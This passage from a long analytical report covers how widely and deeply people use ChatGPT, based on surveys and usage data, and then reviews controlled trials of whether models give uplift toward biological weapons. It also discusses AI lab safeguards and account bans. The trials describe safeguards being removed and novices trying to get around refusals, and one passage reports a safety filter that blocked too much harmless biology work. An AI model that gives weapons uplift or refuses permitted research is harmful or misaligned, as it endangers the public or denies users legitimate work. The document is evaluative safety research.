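Their point about light use is stronger, but it has no historical baseline because the 1984 survey didn't measure hours either. PC use in offices may have been just as light. It seems unlikely that a firm would spend thousands of dollars on a machine and leave it idle most of the week, but nobody has the data to confirm this.

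### Twenty-six messages a week

OpenAI's records show more directly how heavily people use ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2025), analysed about a million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Automated classifiers labelled the topic and purpose of one sampled message from each conversation, so no researcher had to read it. The study excluded deleted chats, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of having their chats used for training or gave their age as under 18. It wasn't independent of OpenAI or of the researchers who argue that AI has spread fast, since Deming co-wrote it with several OpenAI employees.

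By July 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, which works out at

$$\frac{18\ \text{billion}}{700\ \text{million}} \approx 26 \text{ messages each a week,}$$

or between three and four a day. Heavy users pull this average up, and a study of donated chat histories, discussed below, suggests by how much: its participants had a mean of 162 conversations and a median of 60. If messages were equally lopsided, the median ChatGPT user would have sent about ten a week.

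Most of the growth in messages was unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues put the share of non-work messages at 53% in June 2024 and 73% a year later, while total messages rose from about 450 million a day to 2.6 billion. Work messages therefore grew a little over threefold and other messages eightfold. Weekly users roughly quadrupled over a similar period, so work messages per user probably fell. That could have happened without people giving up on AI at work, since many new users were presumably students or people with no desk job, and some employers had moved their staff to business plans that the study didn't cover.

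The study also grouped users by when they had signed up. Earlier groups sent more messages per person than later ones, and use had grown within each group, so new users accounted for only part of the growth. This counts against the idea that people try ChatGPT out of curiosity and then lose interest.

OpenAI still publishes such figures in 2026, under the name Signals, and reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after joining. Signals covers only the consumer product, so it leaves out the API and the accounts that employers buy, where much of the most intensive work happens. In OpenAI's 2026 data, non-work messages had fallen back to 69% of the total.

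The 50% rise may partly reflect light users quitting. Suppose half of all new users send one message a day and the other half send three, an average of two. If the light users leave within six months and the rest change nothing, the average among those who remain is three, a 50% rise even though nobody sends more messages. Counting those who quit as sending no messages would instead show a fall from 2 to 1.5. Averages within sign-up groups have the same weakness if they cover only active users. Some of the growth in use per person is probably real, but neither figure shows how much.

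### Browsing records and donated chats

Records from outside OpenAI provide a partial check. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing data from more than 200,000 American households that let the measurement company Comscore track their home computers. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had ever opened ChatGPT on one of those computers, up from 9.3% a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%.

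Dividing the second figure by the first shows roughly how heavily households that had tried ChatGPT used it. If they browsed about as much as other households, ChatGPT took up 1.5% of their browsing time at the end of 2023 and 2.5% a year later. For a household that browses two hours a day, 2.5% is three minutes. Use among these households was therefore rising quickly but from a very low level, so both sides of the dispute can cite these figures.

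The data exclude phones, other chatbots and work computers. That probably explains much of the difference from the surveys, in which about a third of adults reported using generative AI outside work in late 2024. Some survey respondents might also have exaggerated.

Short visits can still be useful, since one answer may replace half an hour of searching. To measure this, Blank and colleagues had to account for differences between people who take up ChatGPT and those who don't. They used households' browsing from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict adoption. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions a chatbot can perform, such as homework help, were more likely to adopt it later. The researchers then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households that had spent more time on such sites and those that had spent less. They estimate that ChatGPT left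 time on productive online tasks unchanged and increased leisure browsing about four and a half times, and they infer that the productive tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient.

The estimated fourfold rise in leisure browsing is hard to believe, because people used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day. The estimate divides one small effect by another. A given increase in exposure was associated with 2.9% more leisure browsing and a 1.9-percentage-point higher chance of having used ChatGPT. The margin of error on the 2.9% runs from about 0.2% to 5.6%, so adoption might have increased leisure browsing by only a tenth, or by much more than fourfold. The direct measures of who opened the site and for how long are much more reliable.

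For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, containing 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. They recruited people through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks, so the sample is young, digitally skilled people who were willing to sell their chat histories. Even in this group, the median participant had 60 conversations, and the middle half had between 15 and 193. For someone who had joined a year before, 60 conversations would be little more than one a week.

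Work made up about 21% of these conversations and coursework about 20%. Personal use made up 55% to 64%, depending on the country. Many people in India and Brazil asked about health, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that most use is unrelated to work, and it means that a workplace survey would miss most of what these people used ChatGPT for. However, they do odd jobs online, so they are bound to differ from office workers.

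The study also followed individuals over time, which the totals from OpenAI can't do. It compared 449 people's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly asked ChatGPT to do a task fell by 3 percentage points, and the share in which they asked for information fell by 10.6. Conversations in which they mostly shared feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 points. (Nearly all of those that a researcher read also contained a question or a request.)

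If experience led people to delegate more of their work, the share of messages asking for a task should have risen. But the amount people delegate can grow even as that share falls. Someone who sent 50% more messages while the share asking for a task fell from 35% to 32% would be delegating 37% more than before. The donated chats also come only from ChatGPT, so people who had moved their serious work to a coding agent would appear to be delegating less.

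### What a survey question counts

By late 2026, one could correctly report that 62%, 53%, 45%, 39%, 25% or 16% of Americans or American businesses used AI.

| Source | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, spring 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI | 62% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
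| St. Louis Fed, May 2026 | Workers | Generative AI "for your job" | 45% |
| FRED Blog, spring 2026 | Employed adults | Generative AI for work in the past week | 39% |
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | Businesses | The business uses AI | About 25% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | AI at work daily | 16% |

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports both the second-highest number and the lowest. Both come from the same respondents, but the share falls by more than two-thirds when the threshold moves from use a few times a year to daily use. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* summarises an earlier YouGov survey that shows the same effect, with 56% of adults using AI tools in 2025 and 28% using them weekly.

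When a survey asks about AI use without specifying a period, people who have tried it only once or twice may answer yes. In late 2024, one in seven people who told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs had not used it in the past week. Estimates also depend on how a survey defines AI. Bick and colleagues' survey described generative AI, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then asked whether people had heard of it. A quarter hadn't, and they skipped the remaining questions. Anyone among them who read AI summaries in a search engine or used a writing tool with a built-in model was counted as a non-user.

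By comparison, the choice of survey panel seems to matter little. When the economists put the same questions to a different company's panel in December 2024, 40.7% reported using generative AI, compared with 39.6% in the original panel. Both panels were online, so they may have included too many people who are comfortable with technology. But a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT in February 2024, close to the economists' 29% later that year.

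The Census figure, which Fortune reported in December 2026, is low partly because it counts businesses rather than workers. For example, a group of 100 firms might include ten with 1,000 employees each and 90 with five. If the ten large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, the business rate is 25%, but those firms employ 96% of the workers. A large firm also counts as a user whether three of its employees use AI or three thousand. Deming offers another explanation in WBHM's *Americans are using AI at fairly high rates*. He says workers often use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing an email to the boss without telling anyone, so the person who fills in the firm's survey may not know.

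### Wide, and still shallow

The three economists have also come to think that use is shallow. In the St. Louis Fed column, they call AI adoption "widespread but shallow", after a survey of nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw up to ten important tasks for their occupation and said which they performed, and those who used AI said which of the tasks it regularly helped with. In over 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But for over 97% of tasks, fewer than half of the people who perform them used AI for them, and the share did not exceed 70% for any task. It was only 61% even for reading documents for technical information, one of the most natural uses.

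The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of work hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same time. If AI users work about as many hours as everyone else, the AI-assisted share of a weekly user's work hours rose from 14.5% to 16.1%, or from 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week.

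The number of weekly users grew by 39%, while the average time each spent with AI grew by only about 11%. Models improved enormously in those seven quarters, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this sort of lag. But new users usually use AI lightly at first, which lowers the average, so people who were already using it in 2024 may have increased their use by much more than 11%. Six hours a week is also well beyond occasional experimentation.

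According to the St. Louis Fed column, workers with at least six months' experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explained little of the difference between people doing similar work. The economists think learning to use AI takes effort but then helps with many tasks. That sounds right, but keen people probably both start earlier and use AI for more tasks, so enthusiasm may explain some of the apparent effect of experience.

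Employers also affect how widely AI is used. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that workers in the United States use AI much more than those in Europe. Differences in the workforce and the mix of firms explain an important part of the gap, but adoption also depends closely on how firms manage people and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Europeans can use the same free chatbots as Americans, so price can't be the main obstacle. This is some of the best evidence for the view that organisations determine how fast AI use spreads.

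### Programmers and scientists

Workforce averages include many people who have little use for AI in their jobs. Only 5% of animal caretakers use it, compared with around 80% of computer programmers, and no survey respondent reported using it to drive a truck. Technology workers also used AI more often than others. The Independent reported that about three in ten used it daily and six in ten frequently, though it saw signs that growth in their use was levelling off. About a quarter of all businesses use AI, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do.

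Science offers a stronger case of deep use. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. American workers as a whole report saving 2.2% of their hours, or 53 minutes of a 40-hour week. If all of that saving went to people who use AI weekly, each would save about two and a quarter hours, a third of what the scientists reported. Scientists reached this level of use less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that deep use always takes decades.

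There are reasons to discount the figure. Google sells AI to scientists, and people who like AI may be readier to answer questions about it. People are also poor judges of the time they save. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, and the same experiment might well show a real gain today, but people wouldn't necessarily estimate it more accurately. Errors in these estimates affect the 2.2% as much as the seven hours.

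The scientists' survey also contains evidence for the other side. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, testing and checking become the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it back. A laboratory can therefore use AI extensively and still produce results only a little faster until it can run more experiments.

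Programmers and scientists are unusually well placed to use AI because they mostly work on screens, can choose their own tools, and can often check an answer by running the code or looking at the data. Nurses and court clerks have few of these advantages. Medical secretaries mostly handle text, and a common measure of which jobs AI can help with predicts that 61% of them would use it. Only 17% do, probably because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. But you can't always tell from a job title who faces such obstacles. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI for some part of their jobs, about double the prediction.

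### Measures that would separate the two views

Another survey showing 65% or 70% of people using AI would not resolve the dispute, because both sides can explain a high user count. They differ more in what they predict for people who already use AI. If AI is spreading deeply and fast, people who started using it in 2024 should, on average, use it for more tasks and more hours each year, even when those who quit are counted as zeros. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of these people should level off at a few convenient uses until their employers reorganise the work. The task survey behind the St. Louis Fed column could test this well if it were repeated with the same workers. If the share of tasks with majority use rose from 3% to 20% within a couple of years, that would cast serious doubt on the view that AI is spreading slowly.

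Hours of assistance, like message counts, will become a worse measure as agents improve, because a few minutes of instructions can start hours of work. It would be better to measure how much finished work came from AI and how long people spent checking and correcting it. Productivity would help too, but national figures change for too many reasons, so it would be more informative to compare similar firms in the same industry, some of which have redesigned jobs around AI while others have only given staff a chatbot. A large gain in the first group and almost none in the second would support the electric-motor story, in which firms have to reorganise before they benefit. If both groups gained about the same, that would suggest they don't have to.

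The PC comparison should also measure time from a different starting point. A survey that asks "Do you use Generative AI?" counts someone who asked GPT-3.5 for a poem in 2023 the same as someone who has an agent write software today. A survey could instead ask about one capability, such as handing over a task that would have taken a person a full day, and measure adoption from the date when a model could first do it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that it will take many years for most of the people who could benefit to do this regularly, while the view that AI doesn't face the usual barriers implies a year or two.

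## 2024–2026: Controlled trials of whether models help people do harm

Researchers use controlled trials to test whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, which surveys of workers can't show. The trials estimate uplift, the factor $u$ in the formula for expected harm. Most published trials concern biological weapons, because an attack with a contagious disease could kill so many people. In trials since 2025, people working at a computer have usually done much better with a model than without one. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with models finished the work no more often than novices with only the internet.

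### How an uplift trial works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, which get the same task and the same amount of time. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use an AI model. If the groups are large, random assignment should give them similar proportions of talented and motivated people. The difference between the groups' results is then an estimate of uplift.

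Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a safe substitute task. Participants may write a plan that experts grade, answer hard biology questions, or carry out harmless laboratory procedures that need similar skills. The graders shouldn't know who had the model, since a grader who expects it to help might grade those answers generously. Researchers can't hide this from the participants, and those without the model may try less hard.

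Whom a trial should recruit depends on the threat it studies. Novices far outnumber trained biologists, so a model that let novices do expert work would greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. Biologists need less help, and even a modest amount might let one of them overcome the last obstacle.

Researchers often turn off some or all of a model's safeguards. These trials measure $u$, the uplift for someone who has already got past those safeguards, but not $s$, the chance that the safeguards fail. If uplift is ten percentage points without safeguards, and safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the average person who tries gains one percentage point.

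Search engines now show AI summaries above their results, so researchers have to block these summaries or tell participants in the group without a model to avoid them. The trials therefore compare a model with roughly the web of 2022 rather than with search as it works today.

### Two null results in early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists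 and 0.25 points higher in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 saved no time.

Biologists seem to have gained more than students, but they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards.

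A gap that is "not statistically significant" may still be real. The term means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a gap of that size. Each of the four groups had only about 25 people. If scores on a single task typically differed by two points from person to person (an invented figure), a trial of this size would detect a true gain of 0.88 points on that task less than half the time.

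OpenAI also set a stricter threshold for significance because it was comparing many outcomes at once. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons would produce about one false alarm on average even if the model had no effect. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome. It also doubted that significance was the right standard, since missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm in a test meant to give early warning of danger.

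The other trial came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 teams of three people play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Expert graders didn't consider any of the plans viable. The plans all scored "between being untenable and problematic", according to the summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

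The two sets of teams did not differ significantly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 in a table of past trials, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, one unusually able biologist could noticeably change the average. The models also had their ordinary safeguards, and refusals hindered some teams.

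Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it had tested only whether they improved attack plans. A fairer reading is that the models of 2023 gave no large, obvious advantage in planning an attack. Anthropic got a similar null result in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

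### Anthropic and OpenAI take precautions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use biological or similar weapons. The safeguards include automated classifiers that scan conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous content.

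Part of the evidence was a new planning trial, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten outside contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards for the trial. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

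Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable and that five times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which the company considered too close to the lower limit to be sure. That caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 percentage points for both the internet and Opus 4 groups. If this is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a margin of error, the range is wider.

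The upper threshold makes less sense, because this trial could not have shown fivefold uplift. The internet group scored 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, their score would have been only four times as high. The trial could only have cleared Opus 4 or left the question open.

Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. Outside specialists who questioned Opus 4 found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, and the model did much better than its predecessor on long virology tasks. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the company's threshold of 27. Anthropic called its decision precautionary, since it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous but had not shown that it was.

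Two months later, OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. As a precaution, it treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, and it did the same for GPT-5 Thinking in August.

Opinion at RAND was also changing. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. They had not taken part in the 2024 trial, and they relied on examples of what models would explain rather than on a comparison between groups. Such examples can show that a model gives useful answers, but not how much more it helps a person than a search engine would.

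Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the difference between its result and RAND's to better models. This is plausible because Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 improved scores by very different amounts in the same trial. But Anthropic also used individuals instead of teams, a different scoring system and models without safeguards, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure model progress alone.

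### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A plan on paper doesn't show whether someone could carry it out. Anthropic first tested this in a 2024 pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those without it, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another small pilot, with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had no laboratory experience.

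*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger trial by the research group Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but not technique, and left them to work out which materials and equipment to use.

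An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers turned off. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. To keep the assessment blind, two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before other staff tested them. The researchers had registered in advance that their main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

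Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. A survey of biology experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had produced forecasts of 12% and 27%. The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%, which gave the trial about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, nearly double.

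Models seem to have helped with smaller steps. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and on average they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates was just short of statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, all except the final stage of a task that involved assembling DNA.

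When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably didn't have a large effect. That seems right for these models and these people, although an effect at the top of the range would not be negligible.

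Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models helped less, while those without access increasingly believed that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. People who used models more heavily were no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). That is about $12,000 per participant, though METR notes that some written biology benchmarks cost a similar amount. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released newer models.

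### Novices at a computer

The results were very different when novices didn't have to do laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did a single task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, but had their usual safeguards.

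Access to models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and expert virologists 22%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their lower score doesn't mean that the novices had become better virologists.

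Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models averaged 25%. Some novices presumably rejected correct answers or didn't know what to ask.

Models gave no benefit on one set of tasks, where people with them scored 53%, slightly below the 58% of people without them. Both groups had received the scientific paper on which the tasks were based. Much of a model's usual advantage may come from finding the right information, which would matter less once someone has the key document. However, the result is hard to interpret because the participants' instructions for these tasks accidentally left out a required section, and the models sometimes refused to help.

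Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, but that conclusion is too strong. Many exam-style questions look like ordinary biology, so there is little reason for a safeguard to block them. Someone asking for help with an actual attack would have to reveal more.

### Why written and hands-on results differ

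The two kinds of result conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an attacker needs a sound plan and then the skill to carry it out. For illustration, treat Anthropic's scores as the chances of producing a sound plan, 25% without a model and 63% with one, and assume a 10% chance of succeeding at the practical work in either case. The overall chances of success are

$$0.25 \times 0.10 = 2.5\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.63 \times 0.10 = 6.3\%.$$

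The model makes success two and a half times as likely. But in a trial the size of Active Site's, about two people in the internet group and five in the model group would succeed, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

Practical skill is hard to learn from text. A novice has to recognise healthy cells by eye and keep samples free of contamination, and a video may teach this better than a written explanation. Wrong answers also waste more time in a laboratory, where a person who follows bad advice with living cells may lose several days before noticing. Someone answering a written question can check an answer against another source in a minute.

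Some of the difficulty that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill came from bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting the practical work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group requested the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggests a 21% success rate for the practical part.

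The notebooks told another story. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had gone wrong before their practical skill could make a difference. (The 29 may also have been more capable in general, in which case the others might have failed later anyway.)

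Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, particularly when participants worded their questions poorly. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift even if novices had no better laboratory skills. However, better answers to old questions don't necessarily mean better help over eight weeks of work.

### Who took part, and with which models

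| Trial | Participants | Models and safeguards | Result with models, against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4, with refusals removed for biologists only | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for biologists, 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams of three | Unnamed models, ordinary safeguards | No significant difference between plans |
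| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | Plans scored 63%, against 25% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 laboratory novices | Mid-2025 models, safety classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 biology novices | Mid-2025 models, ordinary safeguards | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% |

None of these groups resembles the general public, but an average over a billion ChatGPT users would be a poor measure of danger, since nearly all of them have no interest in weapons. The participants aren't much like attackers either. OpenAI excluded anyone with a criminal record, and Active Site paid people by the hour and barred them from studying at home. A determined attacker could spend years on the work or recruit someone with training, but would have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory in secret,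 while Active Site provided both.

Trial results are also hard to translate into risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently thought that other obstacles, or a shortage of people who want to cause an outbreak, would offset much of the effect. Their prediction is informed guesswork, and they had overestimated how many novices would succeed.

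### Newer models

Most public evidence on late-2026 models comes from company evaluations, and no laboratory trial of one appears to have been published yet. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. With Opus 4, Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out such help for people with basic training.

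Experts also seem to benefit. Anthropic ran a planning trial for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which 33 biologists with PhD-level training took part. Those with access to a model averaged 0.64, significantly higher than the 0.37 average for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

These results don't describe what an ordinary subscriber gets. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block some biology work, while vetted users of Mythos have looser safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because it had been stopping too much harmless work. Fable 5 still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or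 weapons. The uplift available to the public therefore depends on the safeguards as well as the model, and can change without a new model.

Faster trials may help researchers keep up with new releases. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was unrelated to misuse, and the pilot compared Fable 5 only with an older model. To measure total uplift, a biosecurity trial with this design would need a third group with only the internet.

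### Cybersecurity and fraud

Comparable trials are hard to find outside biology. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) uses a survey and other methods to study novices learning through capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems. Such work can show where beginners find AI useful, but contest systems always have a flaw to find, and the organisers don't try to stop the players.

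Cybersecurity tests have less need for human participants, because evaluators can give a model a copy of a real system and see whether it breaks in by itself. This is closer to a real attack than a written plan is to making a virus. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra concerned this ability. But testing the model alone doesn't show how much the model would help a skilled criminal group that already has good tools, or whether a beginner would know what to do with the access.

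Fraud should be easier to measure than either. Researchers could randomly assign consenting people to receive harmless test messages written with or without AI, then count how many click on a link. If 10% normally click and AI raises this to 12%, a trial would need about 3,800 recipients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that large is impractical in a laboratory but easy by email. It would measure only the first step of a fraud, since a criminal still has to persuade the victim to pay, and it would not measure the savings from having a model write to thousands of people at once.

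## 2025–2026: Recorded misuse as the number of users grew

Most evidence of how people have misused AI models comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. A company may record more misuse because more people misuse its models, because it catches more of them, or because it has changed its rules. The published totals don't separate these causes, so they can't show whether misuse rose in proportion to the number of users.

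### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic's series covers four half-years, starting with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Half-year | Accounts closed | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals | Child-safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 421 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 5,005 |
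| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 15,079 |

Bans of Claude users fell by 37% in early 2025 and then more than doubled. The fall seems more likely to reflect a change in enforcement than a drop in misuse, because chatbots were gaining users quickly at the time.

The number of bans is a product of three things:

$$\text{bans} = \text{accounts} \times \text{share that break a rule} \times \text{share of those caught}$$

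Anthropic publishes the number of bans but not the factors behind it. If the number of accounts rose by half, the share breaking a rule stayed the same and Anthropic caught twice the share of those accounts, bans would triple. Dividing bans by accounts would then make rule-breaking appear twice as common.

The stated reasons for bans also changed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave breaking the company's Usage Policy as the only reason. By January 2026, Anthropic had added breaking its consumer terms, commercial terms or supported regions policy. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a help page, also lists signing up from an unsupported location. A student banned for using Claude for homework in an unsupported country may therefore count the same as someone banned for writing malware. It isn't clear whether Anthropic began counting such bans in late 2025 or only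 began describing them more fully.

Nor does each banned account represent a different person, since a single reseller, or a laboratory copying Claude, may open thousands.

Some of the bans were mistakes. In each of the last two half-years, about 3.5% of banned users appealed, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have banned users more broadly and caught more innocent people, or it may have become more willing to reverse bans. If users who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent, 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is surely lower, since innocent users are more likely to appeal, but it is probably higher than the 42,000 bans reversed on appeal.

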